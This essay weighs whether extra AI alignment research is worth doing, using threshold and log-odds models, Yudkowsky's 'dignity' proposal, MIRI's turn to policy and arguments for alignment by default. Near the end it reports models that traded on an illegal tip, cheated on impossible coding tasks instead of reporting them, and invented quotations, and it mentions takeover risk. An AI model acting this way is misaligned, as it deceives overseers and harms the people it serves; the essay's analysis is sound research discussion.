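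Hubinger considered most language models of the time quite well aligned, but this had not reassured him because people could still check what those models did by reading it, and the misaligned models that researchers had found were bad at hiding their misalignment. Developers had also done little training on long-running real-world tasks, such as running a business, which might reward a system for acquiring resources and power. Someone who thinks D is a million researcher-years and someone who thinks it is 20,000 would expect models like these to behave about equally well, so the models' good behaviour does little to show which estimate is right.

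Michael Dickens disagreed with Hubinger about the easy end of the diagram. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, he pointed out that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes in 1769 and allegedly drove it into a wall. Later engineers could learn from the crash. A similar mistake with a system much smarter than people might kill everyone, so developers could fail at even an easy problem if they have to get it right the first time. Dickens also doubted that the leading companies would take enough care. He put the chance of extinction from misalignment at 10% even if alignment turned out to be easy and methods developed on weaker systems carried over to much smarter ones.

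Some readers replied that the diagram already allows for this. They take "as hard as the steam engine" to mean that developers can find and fix their mistakes as they go, so a problem that allows only one attempt belongs further to the right. Part of the disagreement is about what the axis measures. But Dickens's worry about careless companies applies either way, because people can know how to align a system and still not do it. If they would apply a known solution only 90% of the time, every chance and gain in the threshold model is 0.9 times as large.

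In early 2026, a LessWrong writer who had followed AI safety since 2009 used language models to try to put rough numbers on the axis. The estimates were 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries for steam engine safety, about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo, and 3,600 to 27,000 for AI safety so far, with a middle value of about 10,000. After a similar amount of work to what AI safety has had, the main ideas of steam engine safety were becoming clear, while rocket engineers were still testing missiles. The writer thought AI safety was somewhere between the two, and guessed that the work was about 10% done, or perhaps 20% leaving out the more routine parts.

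The writer admitted that this last figure is a gut feeling, but it shows that a single estimate of D can also make extra work look pointless. If 10,000 researcher-years are 10% of the job, D is 100,000. The writer calculated that in five years the total would grow to about 2.5 times its present size at the current growth rate of about 20% a year, or about four times at 50% a year. If advanced AI arrives then, both totals fall well short of 100,000, so the faster growth appears to achieve nothing. But on Hana's range, updated for the 10,000 researcher-years that have not solved the problem, the faster growth raises the chance of success from 13% to 20%. The writer still favoured faster growth, and hoped that it would at least strengthen the case for slowing AI down.

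### Where the assumptions may fail

Alignment might be a matter of degree. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes it as improving gradually, with more capable models better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If partial progress reduces the risk, extra work has some value long before it reaches D. One way to allow for this is to give each kind of failure its own threshold and add up the gains.

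Rising stakes cause a different problem, because D may grow while people are working. The log-uniform formula depends only on ratios, so the chance of success stays the same if the effort and every possible difficulty both double. On Hana's range, the chance would have fallen by 7.5 points without the extra work, but someone who watched only the chance of success might think the work had done nothing.

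The model also treats all researcher-years as interchangeable, which can be wrong, as P versus NP illustrates. The same LessWrong writer estimated that mathematicians had spent only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on it, far less than rocketry needed, although P versus NP is to the right of Apollo on the diagram. It seems to require a new idea, and adding people may do little to help find one.

Time matters as well as the amount of work. Eliezer Yudkowsky is one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, but in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he did not claim that any of the difficulties he listed would be impossible to solve given 100 years and unlimited retries. Five thousand people working for 100 years and 100,000 people working for five years both put in 500,000 researcher-years. If each experiment has to wait for the results of the last one, the first group will get much further.

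AI systems may soon do much of the research. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, Rohin Shah compared this to hiring, where more work gets done but some of it may look good only because you are bad at evaluating it. If AI systems brought the total from 10,000 researcher-years to a million, the formula would make each human researcher-year worth 100 times less. That would be right if human and AI researchers did the same job. But if the humans checked whether the AI systems' results could be trusted, their work might become more valuable as the number of results grew.

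Some work may help if alignment is easy but do harm if it is hard. A critic of Anthropic argued, in reply to Olah, that building ever more capable models to study them is fairly safe in an optimistic world but very risky in a pessimistic one. The threshold model can't represent this, because in it more effort never lowers the chance of success.

Another assumption is that people will recognise success when they achieve it. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose 25 out of 100 proposed solutions work, and a test passes all 25 but also 15 of the 75 that don't. Developers who stopped work whenever a proposal passed would stop too early in 15 cases out of 40. Better tests could therefore prevent a catastrophe even if they didn't help anyone find a solution.

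Finally, alignment might be impossible. Replying to a reader who raised this about problems in general, Cotton-Barratt said that if a problem has probability p of being solvable, the value of working on it is p times what it would be if the problem were certainly solvable. As work fails, p should fall. If Hana starts with p at 80%, she should lower it to 75% after 10,000 researcher-years without success, and to 50% after a million. Doubling the total work again would then add about 15 points, half of what it would add if she were sure that alignment was possible.

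Few people who work on alignment seem to put p very low. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. That estimate leaves at most 7% for worlds in which alignment is impossible and people build the dangerous systems anyway.

### What failed attempts teach

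A failed attempt at alignment could mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. The threshold model doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it includes only total effort. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, analysed the difference with an economic model of someone looking for a breakthrough. The solver can spend resources to think of a new approach, which is either valid or flawed, and then divides their effort among the approaches they have. Flawed approaches never work, while valid ones eventually do but take longer on average if the problem is hard. The solver doesn't know which approaches are valid or whether the problem is hard.

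If the difficulty were known, the best plan would be to work on each approach for a fixed time, then abandon it for good. Wu proves that when the difficulty is unknown, the solver should go back to abandoned approaches and work longer on the existing ones before looking for each new one.

In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem has a 50% chance of being hard, and a valid approach succeeds at half the rate if the problem is hard. The solver abandons the first approach after 1.06 units of time, spends as long on a second, and then divides their effort between the two. When the solver abandons the first approach, its chance of being valid has fallen to 41% and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. After the second approach has also failed, the chance that the problem is hard is 69%, and the first approach's chance of being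 valid has risen slightly, to 43%. It rises even though the solver hasn't worked on that approach in the meantime, because the second failure suggests that the first was partly due to the difficulty of the problem.

This is a reason not to dismiss an old line of alignment research just because it produced nothing in its first few years, especially if its rivals have since done no better. However, Wu did not apply the model to alignment, and the model assumes that a breakthrough is obvious when it comes.

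Wu also found that if hard problems are merely slow to solve, the solver should never stop looking for new approaches. After enough failure, the solver becomes convinced that all the existing approaches are flawed, and work on a flawed approach reveals nothing about how hard the problem is. The solver's belief about the difficulty therefore drifts back to its starting level, where a new approach was worth trying. The solver in the model prefers to succeed sooner but has no deadline, so this result doesn't carry over directly to alignment, where time may run out.

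If "hard" means impossible, the solver should stop looking after a limited number of approaches. How much each failure should raise their confidence that the problem is impossible depends on how promising the approach was. Suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being impossible, and each approach has a 75% chance of being valid if the problem is solvable. After two approaches have been tried long enough to rule them out, the chance that the problem is impossible is 94%. If each approach had only a 10% chance of being valid, the same two failures would raise it to just 55%. Anyone who cites the failure of past alignment proposals as evidence that alignment is impossible therefore needs to say how likely those proposals were to work if alignment is possible.

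## When near-certainty of success or failure makes effort matter less

People who think alignment is almost certainly impossible, or almost certainly easy, usually expect extra work to change little. Under the log-uniform distribution, however, doubling the effort adds the same number of percentage points whether the chance of success is 10% or 80%. A model based on odds matches their expectation better, since effort has the most effect when success and failure are about equally likely, and its effect shrinks towards zero as either becomes certain.

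The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. An 80% chance gives odds of 4 to 1, and a 1% chance gives odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero at a 50% chance, positive above it and negative below it. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so adding 0.1 always multiplies the odds by about 1.105.

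| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds | Gain from adding 0.1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 | 0.9 points |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 | 0.1 points |

The same amount of extra work is worth about 25 times as much when alignment's chance of success is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% therefore expects the same small gain from that work as someone who puts it at 99%.

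### The hidden-difficulty model

Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato developed this into a model of effort in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), starting from an idea by Owen Cotton-Barratt. Their opening example is a campaign to get a bill through a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and will vote based on their own judgement and what constituents tell them. In the other, the mayor has probably already taken a firm position that most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which side the mayor is on. The campaigner gives the bill a 50% chance in both versions, but lobbying a few members looks much more useful in the first.

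The model assumes that an outcome has an "objective" chance, p, which people may not know. It also assumes that each unit of effort adds the same amount, a, to the log-odds, whatever p is. If b is the log-odds on the present course and x is the extra effort, then:

log-odds of success = b + a × x

gain in probability per unit of effort = a × p × (1 − p)

The second line follows from the first because log-odds equal ln(p) − ln(1 − p), whose slope with respect to p is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)). The reciprocal, p(1 − p), is the change in p per unit change in log-odds when the change is small. With a = 0.1, the formula reproduces the last column of the table. It is less accurate for large changes, where it is better to calculate the new odds and convert them back to a probability.

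In a 2022 forum discussion, Thomas Kwa suggested a reason why effort might act on the log-odds of success. Suppose alignment succeeds if research quality reaches some threshold, and luck makes the actual quality vary around an average, following a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Extra work raises the average, and each point of increase adds the same amount to the log-odds, however high the threshold is.

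If luck has a scale of 10 points, one extra point of quality adds 0.1 to the log-odds of success. When the bar is level with the average, the chance of success is 50% and the extra point adds 2.5 percentage points. When the bar is 46 points above the average, the chance is 1% and the extra point adds 0.1 percentage points. The research improves by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it would still need extraordinary luck to clear the bar.

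### When nobody knows the chance

The campaigner in the second version of the story believes that p is either very high or very low. To find the expected gain, we average p(1 − p) over the values that p might have. This average is the mean of p minus the mean of p², and the mean of p² is the square of the mean plus the variance, so:

expected gain = a × (mean × (1 − mean) − variance)

The mean is the single probability someone would give if asked for one. The variance measures how widely the possible values of p are spread around the mean. It is never negative, so uncertainty about p can only reduce the expected gain. All the beliefs in this table have a mean of 50%, and a = 0.1.

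| Belief about p | Variance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | 0.083 | 1.7 points |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.125 | 1.25 points |
| Either 10% or 90%, equally likely | 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| Log-odds equally likely to be anywhere between those of 0.01% and 99.99% | 0.196 | 0.5 points |
| Either 1% or 99%, equally likely | 0.240 | 0.1 points |

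The last belief is polarised, meaning that it splits most of its weight between success being nearly certain and success being nearly impossible. Someone who holds it would report a 50% chance of success, the same as someone in the top row, but should expect about a twenty-fifth of the gain.

This is another way to explain why Ana and Ben, who both put the chance of success at 50%, expected such different gains from a tenth more effort. They could agree that the extra effort adds 0.08 to the log-odds. If Ana is sure that p is 50%, she expects a gain of 2 percentage points. If Ben thinks p is either 1% or 99%, he expects a gain of 0.08 points, which rounds to his figure of 0.1.

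Forethought starts from the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about a probability. It puts about 41% of its weight below 10% or above 90%, twice as much as a uniform distribution, which treats all values as equally likely. Moorhouse prefers the Jeffreys prior because the uniform distribution makes a chance between 45% and 55% a thousand times more plausible than a chance below one in 10,000, which is a strong assumption to make without any knowledge.

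Even so, the Jeffreys prior only halves the expected gain. Losing most of it requires confidence that p isn't in the middle. Suppose the person in the last row moves 10% of their belief to p being 50%, leaving 45% at each extreme. The expected gain rises from 0.1 points to 0.34, and nearly three quarters of it comes from that 10%. Believing that alignment is probably either hopeless or fine is therefore not enough to make extra work worthless, because it leaves some chance that p is in the middle, where extra work helps a lot.

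### From flourishing and survival to alignment

Moorhouse and Attubato wrote about survival, meaning that humanity avoids a disaster that destroys almost all the future's potential value, and flourishing, meaning that humanity reaches a mostly great future if it survives. They mention AI takeover as one threat to survival. Applying their model to alignment extends their work, and their numbers don't necessarily apply there.

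Here, p is the share of surviving civilisations that would flourish if today's civilisation were run many times with differences too small for anyone to notice. Moorhouse's best guess is that p is close to zero. He gives perhaps a 10% chance that it is between 10% and 95%, with a small peak in probability near 100%. This uncertainty makes the expected gain from work on flourishing about 60% lower than if he were certain that p equalled the mean of his estimates.

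For survival, he guesses that the reduction is smaller because we know more about it. Nuclear near misses seem to rule out worlds where survival is guaranteed. We can also easily imagine how humanity might survive, for example if technology mostly stopped at its present level, which people have survived so far. After both corrections, survival looks about twice as good relative to flourishing as it did before, which implies a reduction of roughly 20% for survival.

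Moorhouse was struck by how small these penalties were, even for someone almost certain of the outcome. With so much uncertainty about everything else, he wrote, "even a 2x update in either direction feels like small change." A factor of two is small compared with the factor of twenty between Ana and Ben, or with the disagreements about how much one researcher can achieve.

The penalty for alignment could be larger than the one for survival. Nuclear near misses are no evidence about whether alignment is easy, and a halt to technology would avoid the problem without solving it. If alignment has a fixed technical difficulty, it is equally hard in every copy in the thought experiment, and only human behaviour varies, such as who takes up the research, which ideas occur to them and whether a company delays a release. If this behaviour matters little compared with the difficulty, p is close to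 0 or 100%, and we don't know which.

If they matter a lot, p could be somewhere in the middle. Moorhouse thought that looking at our own civilisation, instead of at all civilisations at a similar stage, should shift belief somewhat towards the middle. Ours could easily have been clearly doomed or clearly well organised, but it is neither. Someone who thinks alignment depends mainly on how careful companies and governments are might reason the same way about p.

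Anthropic's three scenarios can be used to estimate roughly how much near-certainty reduces the expected gain from extra work. Suppose someone considers the three equally likely and puts p at 99% in the optimistic scenario, 50% in the intermediate one and 1% in the pessimistic one. With a at 0.1, the expected gain is 0.9 percentage points, which is 64% less than if p were 50% in all three. More than nine tenths of that gain comes from the intermediate scenario. These inputs are invented, but readers can substitute their own.

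### What an extreme probability leaves open

Near-certainty reduces the gain from extra work by a fraction, but the size of that gain also depends on a, and nobody knows a for alignment. Forethought notes that a differs enormously between problems and can change as work on a problem continues. Someone who thinks success has a 1% chance might know of a neglected project that would add 1 to the log-odds, raising the chance to 2.7%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% might know only of projects that would add 0.01 to the log-odds, each raising the chance by a quarter of a percentage point. The pessimist would then have nearly seven times as much reason to work.

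For a given a, the expected gain is at most a × mean × (1 − mean). It reaches that maximum when p is known exactly, and it is zero only when someone is sure that p is either 0 or 100%, even if they don't know which. If a is 0.1, a person whose mean is 50% could expect a gain of anywhere from 0 to 2.5 points, and a person whose mean is 1% could expect at most 0.1 points. Extra work can therefore be useless even when the mean is near 50%, and a mean near 0 or 100% limits the gain only if there is also some reason to think that a is not large.

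The amount a that extra work adds to the log-odds of success may also differ between easy and hard worlds, in which case the formula with the variance no longer applies. For the person who thinks p is either 1% or 99%, work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds in both cases raises the overall chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points. If the work adds 1 in the hard case and nothing in the easy one, because companies would do the same work anyway if the problem were easy, it raises the chance by about 0.8 points. If hard means impossible, the work adds nothing there, and any benefit must come from the easy case. A project's value therefore depends on how much it would help in each world as well as how likely each world is.

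This seems to conflict with the log-uniform result, where Hana at 25% and Ivan at 75% agreed about the value of another researcher-year. Most of the conflict disappears once we allow for how unsure Hana and Ivan are, because the level of p matters much less to someone who has very little idea what it is than to someone who is sure of it. For the person in the table whose log-odds could be anywhere between those of 0.01% and 99.99%, the mean is 50% and the expected gain is 0.5 points. If we slide the whole range down, so that it runs from about one in a million to 99%, the mean falls to 25% but the expected gain is still 0.5 points. This is because the range still includes the middle region, where effort has most effect, and that region still has the same share of the probability.

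Near 0%, the two models can still produce very different estimates. On a range as wide as Hana's, doubling the effort adds 7.5 points even for someone who starts at 1%. If doubling instead adds 0.3 to the log-odds, it adds about 7.5 points at 50% but only about 0.3 points at 1%.

Which answer is better depends on why the chance is low. It may be low because hardly any further work is planned. Hana, for example, thinks that after 10,000 researcher-years of failure, a small further effort has only a small chance of being enough, but that another 10,000 researcher-years would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. The chance may also be low because all the evidence suggests that alignment needs far more work than people will do, in which case doubling the work would achieve very little. A pessimist who says "1%" should explain which reason they have in mind.

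### Movability and tractability

Forethought calls the gain in probability per unit of effort "movability", to avoid confusion with tractability in the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. If E is the total effort, the two are related as follows:

movability = tractability × (1 − p) ÷ E

In the earlier example with 1,000 people, this gives 0.1 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000, or one in 20,000 per extra person, as before. The formula for movability includes E and 1 − p, which already account for neglectedness and the size of the remaining problem, respectively. To get the value of an extra unit of effort, we only need to multiply movability by the value of success.

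The two measures can give different results for the same improvements. Raising the chance of success from 80% to 90% halves the chance of failure, and so does raising it from 98% to 99%. If both take the same percentage increase in effort, the two problems are equally tractable. But the first improvement adds ten percentage points and the second adds one, so if the total effort is also the same, the first problem is ten times as movable.

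In the hidden-difficulty model, movability is a × p × (1 − p), so tractability equals a × p × E. A problem becomes more tractable as success becomes more likely, because the same amount of work removes a larger share of the remaining risk. This corrects the earlier calculation, in which lowering the chance of failure from 50% to 5% made one more researcher worth a tenth as much. If a stays constant, importance falls to a tenth but tractability nearly doubles, so the researcher is worth about a fifth as much. Raising the chance of failure from 50% to 95% also reduces the researcher's value to about a fifth, because importance nearly doubles but tractability falls to a tenth.

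### Yudkowsky's proposal to count in log-odds

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that doubling its chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed measuring work instead by how much it raises the log-odds of survival, which he called "dignity". A project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity, or 0.69 in natural log-odds, even if the chance remains almost zero. Despite the April Fools' date, only the title and the last answer were jokes, according to a clarification he endorsed. His colleague Rob Bensinger explained that the 0% was not meant literally.

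One of Yudkowsky's reasons was motivation, since it is hard to keep working when success seems out of reach and nothing you do visibly changes that. Another was that desperate people talk themselves into fantasies. They think "if this is true we're doomed, so I may as well assume it's false", and then do the same with the next unpleasant fact. Someone who makes five independent assumptions like this, each with a 20% chance of being right, is planning for a world that has a 1 in 3,125 chance of existing. Yudkowsky thought the resulting schemes were usually harmful as well as hopeless. He expected that if humanity did survive, it would be because something went unexpectedly well and people who had kept working on the real problem were ready to use it.

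Paul Christiano gave similar advice in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, also from 2022, although he was far less pessimistic. He argued that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who bet on that will probably guess wrong about what makes it easy, and that raising the log-odds of success is a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. If there are ten equally likely ways for alignment to be easier than it looks, a project that helps in all of them is worth ten times as much as one that helps just as much but in only one.

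In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepted the aim of raising the log-odds for the sake of argument, but found talk of dying with dignity "demotivating and depressing". He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win. He and Yudkowsky can agree about which projects to choose and differ only about what keeps people working on them.

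Christiano also liked log-odds as a way for people with very different forecasts to discuss the same research. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he imagined that an "incredible smashing success" on a problem they both thought important might lower his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%.

| | Risk before and after | Odds of success before and after | Rise in log-odds | Gain in probability |
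|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 20% to 10% | 4 to 1, then 9 to 1 | 0.81 | 10 points |
| Yudkowsky | 99% to 98% | 1 to 99, then 2 to 98 | 0.70 | 1 point |

The two changes are nearly the same size in log-odds but differ by a factor of ten in probability. Christiano concluded that people were mixing up disagreement about how much a result helps to solve the problem with disagreement about how likely we are to fail regardless. He thought they mostly disagreed about the likelihood of failure.

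Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Two people can agree that finding the first digit is worth 3.3 bits of progress, even if one thinks there are three dials and the other thinks there are ten. But log-odds leave out how much the chance of success changes in absolute terms. With three dials, finding the first digit raises the chance that a single guess opens the lock from one in 1,000 to one in 100. With ten, it raises it from one in 10 billion to one in a billion. Finding that digit is worth the effort with three dials, but with ten it is worthwhile only if more digits will follow.

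Yudkowsky hoped for larger gains, since he thought that enough contributions might add up. Seventeen doublings of the odds would raise a one in 100,000 chance to 57%. The first doubling would add 0.001 percentage points and the last about 17. One critic objected that anyone who expected a long run of such gains should already have a higher probability of success. One in 100,000 might be the chance on the present course, but it can't also be the overall forecast of someone who expects the other sixteen doublings.

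The same critic pointed out that maximising average log-odds leads to bad choices. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5% chance of survival for certain, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1% or a 1% chance. The second plan is better, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But its average log-odds are −5.75, compared with −5.29 for the first, so someone maximising average log-odds would choose the first plan, which is more likely to end in extinction.

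Yudkowsky replied by comparing log-odds to a gambler's bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling their money, because losing would end the game. Similarly, when success needs a long series of improvements, it makes sense to accumulate them steadily and avoid gambles that could wipe out earlier gains. But he agreed that the probability itself is what counts in the long run. He also used it to decide how hard to work, writing that he worked hardest, to the point of partly burning himself out, when survival seemed to have about a 50% chance and the curve was steepest, and that by 2022 he was trying a little less hard.

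## How pessimists and optimists both conclude that extra work is not worth doing

A pessimist and an optimist can disagree completely about whether alignment will succeed and still give the same advice about working on it. The pessimist argues:

1. On the present course, alignment will almost certainly fail.
2. So extra work on it is not worth doing.

The optimist argues:

1. On the present course, alignment will almost certainly succeed.
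2. So extra work on it is not worth doing.

The pessimist and the optimist each estimate P(E) and then draw a conclusion about the marginal effect of extra work, but neither conclusion follows from P(E) alone. The pessimist also has to believe that alignment needs far more effort than any extra work could supply. Otherwise, failure might be likely only because too few people are working on the problem, which would be a reason to add more. The optimist has to believe either that extra work would not prevent the remaining failures or that the remaining risk is too small to matter.

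If the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, extra work changes it little when it is already very low or very high. This gives both pessimists and optimists some support, but they would still need to know how much a given piece of work adds to the log-odds.

### What a probability can rule out by itself

No probability can exceed 100%, so all further work combined can raise the chance of success by at most 1 − P(E). Someone who puts P(E) at 95% can therefore conclude, without knowing anything about alignment research, that more of it would add at most 5 percentage points. If the extra work came to 10,000 researcher-years, the average researcher-year would have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of making the difference.

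If a pessimist puts P(E) at 5%, extra work can raise it by at most 95 percentage points, or about one in 10,500 per researcher-year. That limit rules out almost nothing. The achievable gain may still be tiny, but the pessimist has to show this with something other than the probability, which is enough to give optimists part of their conclusion.

Even for optimists, the limit is rarely low enough to rule out extra work by itself. Suppose a donor will pay for a research programme only if it adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. The limit rules the programme out only if P(E) is above 99.9%, and an optimist who says that alignment will "probably" work is claiming a much lower probability than that.

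Extra work can also do harm by lowering P(E), at worst to zero. If P(E) is 95%, extra work can raise it by at most 5 percentage points but can lower it by up to 95, so an optimist has more reason than a pessimist to check that a project won't backfire.

### MIRI's turn from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, spent most of its history on technical alignment research. It now works mainly on persuading governments to halt the development of AI smarter than people. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained the change in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. He thought it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction.

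The pessimist also needs a second premise, which Bourgon had supplied about five weeks earlier in a *Written statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum. He hoped that alignment was solvable in principle, and thought that a "large (plausibly multi-generational) research effort" would eventually solve it, but time seemed to be running short. Most of MIRI's researchers gave estimates of when AGI would arrive in a poll that autumn, and the median was nine years away. If alignment takes two generations and there are only nine years, hiring more researchers won't solve it in time, but a long halt might allow enough time. Bourgon therefore expected little from alignment research "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time".

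He did not treat low odds as a reason to stop. He wrote that policy efforts also seemed "very unlikely to save us", but he did not give up on them, because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

Bourgon had evidence about both of the small chances he was comparing. On the research side, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, had written in December 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". On the policy side, the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments.

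MIRI has kept to this strategy. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". A year later, MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which includes most of its governance work. It still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It said that building superintelligence would by default be lethal, but that the situation was "not hopeless" because people can still prevent anyone from building it. In June 2026, MIRI again described its work as informing policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt (*Announcing*, 2026).

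MIRI therefore bases its view of the value of research on both the probability of success and a separate claim about how much time alignment needs. It is harder to judge how good the evidence for that claim is.

### How well MIRI supports its missing premise

MIRI's leaders are pessimistic for different reasons, which have different implications for extra work. In an exchange quoted in the LessWrong comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky said he no longer believed that this civilisation would reach alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He said people would have to become more intelligent first, because at present they can't tell whether alignment work is "real or bogus". This argument applies directly to extra work, because if nobody can recognise good research, doubling the amount of research also doubles the bad research, and developers have no way to tell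 which to use.

Soares, quoted in the same discussion, said it was "flatly false" that he thought alignment was extraordinarily hard on a technical level, and compared it to other sciences that humanity has mastered. He had little hope because nobody seemed to be working on "the hard bits", and he didn't expect most people to see the need until it was too late. Taken by itself, this reason for pessimism would make extra work on the hard parts look valuable, since a researcher who started on them might add more than anyone else in the field. According to Bourgon, however, Soares and Yudkowsky agreed that humanity should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

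One reader objected that MIRI was concluding too much from failure. By the reader's count, perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Similarly, physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, because they assumed that absolute rest existed. Progress looked impossible until Einstein dropped that assumption.

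Failed attempts are much weaker evidence that alignment is out of reach when they overlap. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment can't be solved in the time available, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of working if it can. After 15 independent failures, the chance that it can't be solved rises to 83%. If the 15 attempts shared so many assumptions that they were equivalent to three independent ones, it rises to only 58%. The reader concluded that the field should support more people with their own approaches to the problem, and worried that the turn to policy would draw them away.

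Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought it had once been too sure that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably too sure that nobody could. He doubted that anyone could be so certain about the difficulty this far ahead. He put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about 50%, which he thought was more than enough to justify a pause, so he could support MIRI's policy without sharing its certainty.

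Even a small doubt about the premise leaves extra research with some value. Suppose someone is 90% sure that no achievable amount of work would help, and otherwise believes Hana's original range, on which doubling the effort from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. The doubling then adds 0.75 points, or one in 1.3 million per researcher-year. If they are 99% sure, it adds 0.075 points. Whether either gain justifies the extra work is a separate question.

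The premise is also a weaker reason against research if a halt is likely to be short. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the strategy update made this argument about mind uploading (running a human mind on a computer), which some people see as a route to safer superintelligence. If a pause is limited or fragile, a field that starts growing now will have trained people ready to use it, whereas an indefinite pause would leave time to build the field from scratch. The same reasoning applies to alignment.

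In a note attached to the update, a MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that it should do technical work to support regulation, such as finding good ways to measure safety. An outside commenter thought that MIRI would probably fail at politics but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". If that happened, the effort E would shrink, partly because of a forecast that was meant to describe the present course.

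### "Most" research, "all" research and the impossible

A forum writer who had been to an AI safety retreat joked that the researchers there fell into two groups: those who thought most safety research was useless, and those who thought all of it was. Only the second opinion implies that more research would achieve nothing, and only if it includes research that nobody has tried yet. If 95% of projects are useless, a donor who can tell which ones can fund the other 5%, and even if nobody can tell, the average project is worth a twentieth as much as a useful one.

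The writer thought this despair was premature. Only about 150 people were working full-time on technical AI safety at the time, so slow progress was to be expected. Wilbur Wright once thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first aeroplane. But the writer also guessed that alignment probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. If that means 20,000 people for 30 years, the total is 600,000 researcher-years, and 150 people would produce 1,500 in a decade. A pessimist could accept all of this and use it as the premise their argument was missing. The Wright story is a better reply because it gives reason to doubt everyone's estimates of difficulty, including the writer's.

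One commenter doubted for a separate reason that a larger field would help. The commenter argued that difficult problems are often solved by a few very good people, and that a field of 10,000 would probably pursue measurable stand-ins for progress, as they thought cognitive psychology had done with statistical significance. Some leading researchers had already complained that newcomers were making their working environment worse. This argument concerns the effect of adding people, so it would apply even if alignment had a good chance of success. It counts against rapid hiring more than against extra work in general, since a donor could instead give the best existing researchers more time and support.

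People also mistake "very hard" for "impossible". In another forum discussion, a commenter argued that newcomers should work on alignment because Yudkowsky might be wrong about its difficulty. Someone replied that newcomers should work on it even if he was right, because he thought alignment was very difficult but not impossible, and he supported some of the research others were doing.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that extra work has some positive effect. The first commenter then made the more practical objection that people who don't give great weight to the far future may not want to spend what could be their last ten years raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2%. The example weakens the objection, because one person who achieved that increase would save eight million people in expectation, out of eight billion, and few would call that a poor use of ten years.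 A realistic figure for one person is far smaller, and the objection becomes stronger as the figure falls.

### Alignment by default

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, made the optimist's case in late 2025. In *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?*, he argued that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". Transformer reports that he quit his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

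Most of Garriga-Alonso's evidence came from the behaviour of language models. In one experiment, Apollo Research had a model play a stock trader, gave it an illegal tip and pressured it to make money. The model traded on the tip. The rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to almost 100% when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso took this to mean that the model was trying to do what its managers wanted. He also pointed out that models often reason in readable text, and that nobody had seen them use it to plan a takeover.

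This is evidence about P(E), and readers disputed some of it. One cited a report that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report the problem. Another described a model that invented quotations from a document it couldn't read. Garriga-Alonso tested the same document and called the result "a bit of an update". His post predates the "series of rogue AI incidents" that MIRI was writing about by late 2026.

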